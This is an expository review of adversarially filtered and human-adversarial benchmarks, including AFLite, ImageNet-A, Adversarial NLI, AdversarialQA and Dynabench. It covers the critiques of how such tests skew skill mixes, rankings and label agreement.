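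The same critique notes that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4. WinoGrande has held up better than HellaSwag in one respect. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the sentence and left only the two possible answers, the model they tested scored 50%, the same as guessing. A benchmark can pass this check easily, though, because two names alone give a model very little information.

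### Results on SNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues then applied AFLite to well-known datasets, including SNLI. The strictest version of the filter kept about 92,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training items.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen items. The fall in the hypothesis-only score shows that the filter removed many of the intended cues. RoBERTa's scores on two other language tests fell from over 90% to 66.2% and 77.7%.

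However, the models in the right-hand column also trained on filtered data. On WinoGrande, that training choice made the difference between chance and 79% accuracy, so some of RoBERTa's 30-point drop may come from the training rather than the test.

People's scores fell by about ten points too, so the filter also removed items that were easy for legitimate reasons, as Le Bras and his co-authors acknowledge. In one removed item, the premise is that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." A model could answer correctly by matching the repeated words or by understanding both sentences, and the predictability score doesn't distinguish between the two.

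Testing models on other datasets, where SNLI's cues should no longer help, is a better check of the argument. Le Bras and colleagues did this with a model trained on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items. The clearest gain was on HANS, a test of sentence pairs that share words or phrases although the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge." On HANS's three types of pair, the model trained on filtered data scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% for a model trained on all of SNLI. A model trained on a random set of 182,000 items did worse than either.

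These gains are large for a training set a third of the size. But the HANS scores cover only pairs for which the right answer is "doesn't follow", so a model that gave this answer more often would also improve. The third score also varied widely between training runs. On Adversarial NLI, whose items people wrote with a model in the loop, the gains were 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points over its three rounds. On two other collections, models trained on the filtered and full sets scored within three points of each other in every category, and those trained on the full set sometimes scored higher.

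AFLite removed 60% of the pictures in ImageNet. The removed pictures look much more alike than the ones it kept, which include a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. The best network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, whereas training on a random 40% of the pictures gave 78.8%.

Le Bras and colleagues also tested these networks on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. The best one scored 10.4% after training on the filtered pictures and 8.5% after training on a random set of the same size. They present this as better generalisation, which is true for a fixed number of pictures. But the same network scored 20.6%, about twice as high, after training on all of ImageNet, so the pictures that AFLite had discarded as too predictable were still useful for training.

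### Dropping the easiest items and keeping only the failures

AFLite is milder than the ImageNet-A filter because it deletes only items that its classifiers reliably get right. Among the six toy items, a rule that kept only items the classifiers usually got wrong would have kept C and D in the first round and deleted E. AFLite kept E because deleting A, B and F removed the cue that had revealed E's label.

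A set made by dropping easy items can therefore include many that a good model answers correctly. RoBERTa supplied the embeddings for filtering SNLI and still got 62.6% of the kept items right. This kind of filtering may also leave enough items to train on. AFLite kept 17% of SNLI's training items and 40% of ImageNet, while the filtering for ImageNet-A kept one dragonfly photograph in a thousand.

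Dropping the easy items also leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than keeping only the items a model fails, because many correctly labelled items of medium difficulty remain. But it separates model performance from human performance less well. Nobody selected the remaining SNLI items for being easy for a person, whereas the students did select ImageNet-A images that way, and people's answers disagree with the label on more than a fifth of the remaining SNLI items.

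## The view that people should search for a model's failures

BERT beat SWAG about two months after SWAG's release, and later models have nearly matched people's scores on HellaSwag, the test that replaced it. Some researchers concluded that models will eventually do well on any fixed test, however well its makers filter it. They proposed that people keep writing new inputs that the current model gets wrong but other people get right. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected the *Adversarial NLI* test this way over three rounds. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) then proposed the method as a new standard for the field.

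A writer who sees the model's answers can work out which kinds of examples it gets wrong and write more of them, while a filter can only select items already in its pool. The failures then become training data for the next model, which the writers also try to fool, so the test should get harder as models improve. The writers' success rate is also a measure of the model's performance.

The model receives the writer's text unaltered, so an item that it gets wrong and other people get right is a natural adversarial example. But people write these items to fool a model, so they aren't a sample of ordinary use, and a high success rate for the writers doesn't mean that ordinary users will see failures at that rate. Kiela and colleagues accept this, but say the worst case is more interesting than the average one because a model in a critical system has to cope with it. However, paid writers look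 for whatever fools the model quickest, and those failures may not be the ones that would do the most harm.

### How Adversarial NLI works

NLI stands for natural language inference, the same three-way task as in SNLI. The premises in Adversarial NLI are passages of several sentences, while SNLI's are short picture captions. A paid writer receives a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely correct", and writes a hypothesis that makes that answer right. The writer then sees the probability the model gives each answer. If the model picks the target, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.

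When the model's answer differs from the writer's, two other people check the pair, and a third checks it if they disagree. The item counts as a confirmed error if two checkers agree with the writer. If two checkers agree with each other but not with the writer, their answer replaces the writer's and the item can only go into the training set. If no two checkers agree, the item is thrown away.

In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neither correct nor incorrect. Another passage is about the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true of the two films in 2019, and both checkers agreed that it was correct.

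The opponent changed from round to round.

1. **Round 1** used BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. The passages came from Wikipedia.
2. **Round 2** used RoBERTa-Large, a stronger model, which had also trained on the first round's items and on a fact-checking dataset. The team trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages again came from Wikipedia.
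3. **Round 3** used RoBERTa-Large copies that had trained on the second round's items too. The passages now included news, fiction, how-to articles and transcripts of court cases and presidential debates.

The test and development sets, with 3,200 items each, contain only confirmed errors. The training set of about 163,000 items also includes the hypotheses that the model got right. Based on the published error rates, the writers produced roughly 16,000 confirmed errors in all, which leaves about 10,000 for training. Natural adversarial examples therefore make up only about 6% of the training set.

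### What the error rates measure

Nie and colleagues report two error rates for each round, along with how hard the writers had to work.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before checking | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Error rate after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Attempts, average | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Attempts, median | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
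| Time, average | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

The first rate is the share of all hypotheses on which the model disagreed with the writer, whether the model or the writer was mistaken. The second rate includes only the disagreements where other people agreed with the writer, so it measures the method's yield.

The check confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3. That drop is consistent with the model improving while the writers don't, because the model's mistakes become rarer and the writers' mistakes make up more of the disagreements.

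Nie and colleagues describe the number of attempts as the number of hypotheses written for a passage until the model errs or the writer runs out of tries. By that description, it doesn't account for errors that the checkers later reject, although the published table labels it as attempts "per verified" example. Dividing 1 by the second error rate gives the number of hypotheses written per usable example, which was about 5 in round 1 and about 12 in rounds 2 and 3.

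The fall from 18.3% to 8.1% is hard to interpret because, between those rounds, RoBERTa replaced BERT, the training data grew, and writers got ten attempts instead of five. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare on Wikipedia passages, because the type of model stayed the same and the main change was the extra training data from round 2. The rate on those passages fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, a modest gain that suggests training on the failures made the next model somewhat harder to fool.

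The writers' methods also changed. An expert tagged 500 items from each round, and the share involving numbers, dates or ages fell from 38% in round 1 to 10% in round 3. Perhaps the models had learned to handle numbers and the writers tried other methods. But the third round's passages also contained fewer numbers, so the writers had fewer to use.

### AdversarialQA and Dynabench

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the method to questions about a passage. Their dataset, AdversarialQA, follows the format of SQuAD, a popular reading test in which the answer is always a stretch of text from the passage. The writer asks a question and highlights the answer, and a program compares this with the model's answer by word overlap:

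F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the writer's answer, and recall is the share of words in the writer's answer that also appear in the model's. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The model wins if F1 is above 0.4. Otherwise the writer wins and the question goes into the dataset.

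The team ran the procedure separately against three models and collected 12,000 questions with each. Before any check by other people, the writers beat BiDAF, an older and weaker network, 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. In the validation and test sets, at least one of three further people could give a matching answer to 88.0%, 85.4% and 82.6% of the questions, respectively. If the same shares hold for all the successful questions, the confirmed error rates would be about 52%, 40% and 36%.

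These rates are several times higher than those in Adversarial NLI, but writers there had to match a given target answer, and the two tasks differ in other ways, so we can infer little from the comparison about which models were weaker. People also found the questions written against stronger models harder. Their average F1 on the test questions was 78.5 for those written against BiDAF and 73.7 for those written against RoBERTa, even after the team removed the questions nobody could answer.

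Some of the failures were due to chance in training. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random start, it gave the exact answer to about 19% of the test questions written against the first BERT, which had got all of them wrong. RoBERTa gained 16% in the same way. Retraining helped ResNet-50 far less on ImageNet-A, probably because that filter was much stricter than the one for written questions, which required only one failure by one model.

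Dynabench turned the method into a website where anyone could try to fool a model. Its first four tasks were inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using casual online workers. For sentiment, they found that workers produced more varied sentences when they edited a line from a real review than when they wrote from scratch. Editing real reviews also keeps the text closer to ordinary writing.

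Kiela and colleagues report validated error rates of 33.2% for inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for sentiment and 43.9% for hate speech. They define the rate as confirmed errors divided by total examples. The inference rate seems too high, because the rate over all three rounds of Adversarial NLI was 9.5%. Dynabench's total of 170,294 inference examples includes those rounds and only about 1,000 newer examples, so the overall rate could not be much above 10% even if every new example were a confirmed error. The question answering rate seems too low, because about 36,000 of the 36,406 examples come from AdversarialQA, and every one of those fooled the model it was written against. Perhaps both rates describe only the newest round.

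The method is also expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and checking an example at close to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They argue that the higher cost could still be worthwhile if the tests last longer. There is some reason to doubt that they will, since RoBERTa, with suitable training, reached an F1 of 73.2 on the AdversarialQA questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5. A test written to beat a weak model goes out of date like any other, so someone has to keep paying for new rounds.

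### Whether training on the failures repairs the model

If the items expose real weaknesses, training on them should improve a model. Adversarial NLI allows a fairly clean check of this with BERT, which was the opponent only in round 1. The table gives BERT's accuracy on each round's test set as Nie and colleagues added training data. Guessing would give 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
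|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

Training on a round's items improves accuracy on that round and barely lowers it on SNLI, but it helps little on later rounds. When BERT was trained on items from round 1, it scored at about chance on rounds 2 and 3. With round 2 items added, it reached only chance on round 3.

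Some of the improvement may not come from understanding either. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. With the passages, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%, a gain of less than three points in each of the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult those rounds are. It also means that the hypotheses contain cues, as SNLI's do, so people evidently keep their habits when they write against a model. The team had kept some writers out of the training data, and models did only slightly worse on those writers' items, so the cues are probably habits that many writers share.

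Bartolo and colleagues found that training on questions written to fool one model also improved performance on questions written to fool another. A RoBERTa model trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions had an F1 of 22.1 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Training on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised this to 39.9, close to the 41.0 from training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself.

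The same training made RoBERTa worse at ordinary SQuAD questions, and the loss was larger when the training questions were written against a stronger model. Its F1 on SQuAD was 82.8 after training on SQuAD data, but 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. Mixing the adversarial questions with the full SQuAD training set avoided the loss and kept the gains. However, the choice of model to write against may not explain these differences, because different people may have written the ordinary and the adversarial questions.

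### A randomized comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a language model of similar size), and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay. Writers facing a model earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled it.

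The researchers then built three training sets for each opponent model. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model. The second was a random sample of all the questions by the same writers, whether or not they had fooled the model, and the third was a random sample of questions by writers who had worked without a model. For each passage, all three sets had the same number of questions.

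The table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on the sets collected with BERT. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Test | No model present | Writing against BERT, random draw | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA (RoBERTa as opponent) | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
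| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Training on the adversarial questions improved results on AdversarialQA and on DROP, whose writers also had to come up with questions that a model got wrong, but worsened results on the other four datasets. Across all twelve outside datasets in the full comparison, a BERT model trained on the ordinary questions did significantly better than one trained on the adversarial questions on nine, and by more than ten points on six. Adding the adversarial questions to an existing training set did less harm than training on them alone, but gave no clear overall benefit.

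Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the experience of writing against a model matters more than whether a question fools it. The gains support this, because the random draw did almost as well as the successful questions on AdversarialQA and better on DROP. The losses fit this conclusion less well. On SQuAD, RoBERTa's score fell by one point when the questions were written against a model, and by another 5.4 when only the successful ones were kept. Keeping only the successful questions also caused the larger drop on BioASQ, NewsQA and TriviaQA.

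There are at least two plausible reasons why keeping only the questions that fool the model does harm. First, it distorts the mix of questions. Of the 1,130 development questions in each set, 148 began with "when" in the set written with no model to beat, 103 in a random sample of those written against BERT, and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so a model trained only on its failures saw few questions about them. Second, this kind of selection tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, and people checked only about a fifth of the questions that the writers produced.

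### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik's writers worked against a model that never changed. The original proposal was to retrain the model after each round, and Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested what happens over many more rounds. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old books in the online library Project Gutenberg. Writers produced hypotheses about these passages, and the model had to decide whether each hypothesis followed from its passage.

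Separate groups wrote hypotheses for 20 rounds with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, or with a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. Other people checked all of them, and the ones they clearly agreed on went into the training data even if they hadn't fooled the model. The final training sets had about 700 hypotheses per passage.

The researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new test hypotheses about the same ten passages without using a model. After the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. Those results then levelled off, while the adversarial data continued to help. By round 20, the model trained on data from the changing opponent scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial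 hypothesis cost about twice as much, but the researchers judged them worth it.

ALBERT, a different model from the opponent, also did best with the data from the changing opponent, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1% for the ordinary data. The data may have helped partly because the writers had to keep finding new ideas. Their hypotheses were longer, more varied and harder to classify without the passage.

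Wallace and colleagues also tested their RoBERTa models on MultiNLI and on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap that Le Bras and colleagues had used. All three training sets gave about the same results there, and none improved on the starting model.

This makes the two studies easier to reconcile than their main findings suggest. Neither found that training on adversarial data generally improved performance on unrelated tests. Wallace and colleagues found a benefit on new questions about familiar passages, and only after several rounds. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round with about three questions per passage, which is closer to the early stage of Wallace's study, when ordinary data also gave better results.

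The two studies differ on whether the training does harm, since Kaushik's models got worse on outside tests and Wallace's did not. Their starting points probably explain much of this. Wallace's team began with a model already trained on several large inference datasets, while the clearest losses in Kaushik's study came from models that learned the task from about 11,000 adversarial questions alone. Wallace's training sets also kept the hypotheses that the model had got right. In most of Kaushik's outside tests in the table, keeping only the questions that fooled the model did more harm than keeping them all.

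Wallace and colleagues hope that the same process with many more passages would produce a broader improvement. That is possible, but their experiment needed 11,000 hypotheses per condition to cover ten passages. *Adversarial NLI* used more than 10,000 passages in only three rounds.

### What happened to the method

Kiela's team first expanded Dynabench. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let researchers upload a model to the platform, which tested it and scored its speed and memory use as well as its accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) then let other researchers set up their own tasks.

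*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) shows that three rounds of model building are enough to reach a perfect classifier in an ideal case, where some available model can get every item right and training always finds the best model for the data it has. Real training falls far short of that ideal, as BERT's 46% on the third round of Adversarial NLI shows.

Adversarial NLI was difficult for the models of its time. GPT-3, a much larger language model from 2020, scored barely above chance when given only a few examples. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI. Most scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3, and RoBERTa-Large, the model those rounds were written to fool, scored clearly below chance. Only the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did better. These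 results predate several generations of models, so they don't indicate how well current systems would do.

Researchers continued to test questions against the best available models after those early models became outdated. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very difficult academic questions, accepted questions from experts only if leading models had failed them. Kiela and colleagues had predicted that as models improved, ordinary online workers would find them harder to fool and experts would increasingly be needed.

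## The view that a filtered test mainly describes the model that filtered it

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) appeared the same year as Dynabench and agreed with its makers that the standard language tests had stopped being useful. Models scored close to or above people on all nine tasks of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, yet experts could still easily find simple questions that the same models got wrong. But Bowman and Dahl rejected the proposed remedy of collecting examples that current models fail on, which they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

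The objection applies both to tests made by filtering existing data and to tests made by people writing examples to fool a model, because the content of either depends on which model the makers chose. A collection of ResNet-50's failures describes ResNet-50, and is evidence about image recognition in general only as far as other models fail on the same pictures.

SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, in effect used BERT to filter whole tasks. Its organisers invited task submissions in 2019 and left out most of them because BERT already did as well as a majority vote of paid workers. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did poorly. By 2021, according to Bowman and Dahl, newer models had effectively solved all eight.

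### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl propose that a good benchmark should meet four criteria.

1. **Validity.** If one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, it should really be better at the task. The items therefore have to cover the full range of language and skills that the task involves, and a model shouldn't be able to reach a near-human score by other means.
2. **Reliable labels.** The makers should remove wrong labels and have some way of handling questions on which careful people disagree. Does "Ed ate a burrito" imply "Ed ate a sandwich"? Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes.
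3. **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. **No reward for bias.** The test should favour a model without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal model that has them.

Selecting items that a model gets wrong does help with statistical power. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a test of 500,000 items, with ten people labelling each one, would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions. A filter avoids much of this expense by removing the items that nearly every model gets right.

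Filtering doesn't address bias or correct labels, though. It can also make a test less valid by removing examples that test skills the task needs, merely because the filter model already has those skills.

### How a filter changes the mix of skills

Suppose a reading test has 10,000 questions, of which 9,000 require finding the sentence that contains the answer and 1,000 require arithmetic with numbers in the passage. The filter model gets 1% of the sentence-finding questions and 30% of the arithmetic questions wrong. Keeping only the questions it got wrong leaves 90 sentence-finding questions and 300 arithmetic questions. Arithmetic therefore makes up about 77% of the filtered test, compared with 10% of the original.

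The new mix can reverse the ranking of two other models. The table assumes that, within each skill, those two models' errors are independent of the filter model's errors.

| | Errors on A | Errors on B | Errors on the full test | Score on the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 1% | 30% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Model X | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Model Y | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 84% |

Model X makes more errors than the filter model and nearly twice as many as Model Y, but it has the highest score on the kept set. Nearly all of its 450 errors on A questions are on questions that the filter deleted. This ranking doesn't depend on the models' errors being independent. If X's and Y's errors overlap with the filter model's as much as possible, X still scores 51% and Y scores 26%.

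Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering a test against one model rewards other models for being "different without being better". They say a team could exploit this deliberately by training a model on none of the filter model's training data, so that it makes different mistakes, but they don't accuse anyone of having done so.

Comparisons of image classifiers suggest roughly how many errors a kept set can miss. In most of the pairs that Mania and Sra compared, the stronger model was wrong and the weaker one right on fewer than 5% of pictures. If the weaker model is the filter and the stronger one is wrong on 20% of pictures, a kept set of the weaker model's failures could miss up to a quarter of the stronger model's errors.

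The problem is smaller if researchers report an ordinary score alongside the filtered one, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for some of their ImageNet-A experiments. Model X's poor reading would then show up on the full test. Bowman and Dahl's argument is strongest against a filtered set that replaces the ordinary test, which is roughly what Dynabench proposed.

### The knee in ImageNet-A

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores of 204 image classifiers on ImageNet-A against their scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. The plot has a bend, or "knee", at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to filter ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary pictures scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is what random guessing would give. Among more accurate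 models, every extra point on the ordinary pictures came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

The bend can be explained by a simplified case in which 1,000 photographs are ordered from easiest to hardest, and each model gets every photograph right up to some point and every one after it wrong. The filter model gets the first 900 right, so the kept set is the last 100. A model that gets only the first 850 right scores zero on the kept set. A model that gets the first 910 right scores 10%, so its one-point lead over the filter model on the full set becomes a ten-point lead on the kept set.

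In general, if the filter model's accuracy is a and another model's accuracy is x, then

score on the kept set = 0 if x ≤ a, and (x − a) / (1 − a) if x > a

Above the knee, the slope is 1 / (1 − a). An ordinary classifier gets 90% or more on these 200 categories, so the slope should be at least 10, which is fairly close to what Taori and colleagues saw. The match can only be rough, because the ImageNet-A photographs came from a different source than ImageNet's, and the filter required more than a single wrong answer.

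On this view, the failures of weaker networks need no special explanation. A network slightly stronger than ResNet-50 starts to classify the photographs correctly, and the supposedly shared weakness begins to disappear.

Taori's plot still supports the finding of Hendrycks and colleagues that classifiers tend to fail on the same images. The simple picture works only because the same photographs are hard for all the models. If the models' errors were independent, there would be no knee. The plot does undermine the idea that the classifiers share a lasting flaw.

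With a slope of 8 or more, almost any small improvement will look large on ImageNet-A. This also changes how we should read the large gain there from the Squeeze-and-Excitation architecture, which Hendrycks and colleagues had taken as a sign that the ordinary test hides real improvements.

Taori and colleagues propose a measure that allows for this, which they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

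Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one. β gives the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ usually reach on the harder test. A model that does exactly as well on the harder test as its ordinary accuracy predicts has a ρ of 0. They found that new architectures added little robustness beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicted.

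ImageNetV2 is an unfiltered test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Models lose much less accuracy on it than on ImageNet-A, but later models have been slow to recover the loss. One of the best results in Taori and colleagues' study was from EfficientNet-L2, a network trained on 300 million additional images. It lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the usual trend. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test in the long run, and they mention BERT's quick success on SWAG as a parallel.

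The single line of difficulty fits language tests less well. It implies that whatever fools the filter model also fools every weaker model, but PIQA, a 2019 test of commonsense knowledge about the physical world, is an exception. Hendrycks and colleagues report that questions BERT got wrong did not reliably fool GPT-1, the weaker model. The two models must therefore have failed on different questions, and a set of BERT's failures on PIQA is more specific to BERT than ImageNet-A is to ResNet-50.

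### Eighteen filter models

ImageNet-A has only one filter, so it can't show how the test would have changed with another. Phang and colleagues systematically varied the filter model, using 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Bowman was one of the researchers, so the study isn't independent of the argument it tests, but its results could have contradicted him.

Phang's team used AFLite, which removes items a simple linear classifier can predict. The original version filters a whole dataset before the split into training and test items. The team wanted to change only the test items, so they modified the procedure.

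1. Take one of the 18 models as the filter, train it on a small part of the training items, and use it to turn all the other items into embeddings.
2. Run AFLite on the training items, fitting many linear classifiers to random parts of them.
3. In each round, have the same classifiers predict the test items as well, and delete every test item that they predict correctly often enough.
4. Give the remaining test items to separately trained copies of all 18 models.

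The test items never influence the classifiers. The filter can delete any number of items at once, and in most cases it deleted more than half in the first round. Every model served as both a filter and a tested model, giving 324 pairings for each task. The researchers repeated the training and filtering three times and averaged the results.

Two of the four tasks were the inference tests SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, ask multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

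Filtering made all four tests harder, and stronger filter models generally made them harder still. On the full MNLI test, the 18 models scored between 60% and 91%. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models still scored far above chance even after the strongest filters.

The models' ranking also changed with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled it badly. On the two multiple-choice tests, better models still tended to score higher, but their exact order depended on the filter.

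Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models. The other is that once only very hard items remain, every model is close to guessing, and small random differences determine their ranking. After the strongest filters, all the MNLI and SNLI scores fell between about 35% and 45%. If such a filter left 500 items, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about four points, enough to move a model past several others. This would largely cancel the gain in statistical power that makes filtering attractive.

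In another of their results, almost every model ranked lower when the test was filtered with the same pretrained model than it did on the full test, typically by several places. No model rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom. Chance can't easily explain this, because random differences would have moved some models up. The tested copy and the filtering copy were trained separately on the task and shared only their pretraining, so the penalty comes from something a model acquires before it sees the task.

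On three of the four tasks, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter model became stronger. If items differed only in difficulty, a harder selection could never help a weak model. Phang's team suggests that weak models depend on crude rules of thumb. A weak filter model keeps the items that break those rules, and weak models then do worse than guessing on them. A stronger filter model gets many of these items right, so they are removed from the test.

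There is less evidence for test sets that people wrote to fool a model. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty in Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, where RoBERTa did worse on items written to fool it than its general ability would suggest. But only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been used to build those datasets, so they don't draw a firm conclusion.

### Less agreement among people

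Five people had labelled every test item in SNLI and MNLI, and the datasets' makers accepted an item if at least three of them agreed on its label. Phang and colleagues could therefore check how much people agreed about the items that each filter kept.

Agreement was very high for the items the filter deleted in the first round, whichever model was the filter. It was lower for the kept items and fell further as the filter model became stronger. The number of kept items doesn't explain this decline, because on these two tasks that number did not shrink steadily as the filter became stronger.

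Suppose three people say that a hypothesis is neither true nor false given the premise, and two say that it contradicts the premise. The majority answer becomes the label, so a model that answers "contradiction" gets no credit, although two of the five people agree with it. In an ordinary test, such items are a minority and have little effect on how models rank. They make up a larger share of a strongly filtered test, so the comparison between models depends more on them.

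Low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Phang and colleagues say it's unclear whether the kept items are mislabelled, ambiguous, or just hard enough that people make mistakes. They suggest collecting more answers for the disputed items and asking models to predict the split in people's answers. In the example above, the right prediction would be 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. This would make use of the disputed items, but it would change the task from giving the right answer to predicting people's answers.

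### Whether better filtering can remove the bias

Phang's results also provide the best reply to Bowman and Dahl. Filtering MNLI with DeBERTa lowered the best models' scores by more than 45 points, including those of models with a different design and different training. If a filtered set described only its filter model, other models would score well on it. The kept items are therefore hard for models in general, and the filter model loses additional points on them. Part of the general difficulty may come from the disputed labels, though, since these lower every model's score without measuring its ability.

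Phang and colleagues suggest reducing the additional penalty by filtering with a varied group of models, or by weighting items according to how many filters select them. They did not test either idea. They note that using several models would take much more computation and would still leave too many disputed items, since every filter model they tried had that effect.

In the earlier reading test, it would help to add a second filter model with the opposite strengths, one that gets 30% of the A questions and 1% of the B questions wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, both fail on about 27 A questions and 3 B questions. Keeping only those questions restores the original mix of 90% A and 10% B, but leaves only about 30 of the 10,000 questions.

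A second filter with the same strengths as the first makes the skew worse. Both models fail on about 90 B questions and one A question, so arithmetic makes up 99% of the kept set. If the two models fail on exactly the same questions, arithmetic's share stays at 77%. Adding filter models therefore helps only if their weaknesses differ, and models from the same period often have similar weaknesses.

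Bowman and Dahl suggest using adversarial methods instead in occasional competitions, where people try to find valid failures of several systems and each system is measured by how much effort this takes. Every system then faces a search aimed at its own weaknesses, so none has an advantage from making different errors than a shared filter model. For routine comparisons, they would keep a test that no model had filtered. Phang and colleagues more modestly recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging how hard a filtered set is by the score of the model that filtered it.

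### How current models score on ImageNet-A

If ImageNet-A mainly describes ResNet-50, later models should eventually do well on it while still having natural adversarial examples of their own. Recent scores are very high. The table gives results from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a family of image models from Meta, labeled "PE", and *MoE-ViE* (2026), which introduced a family whose models use only part of their network for each piece of a picture. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are earlier families that the Meta team used for comparison.

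| Model | Active parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 billion | 76.2% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 71.4% | 55.0% |
| PE-B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| MoE-ViE-B | 0.1 billion | 79.3% | 72.5% | 68.0% |
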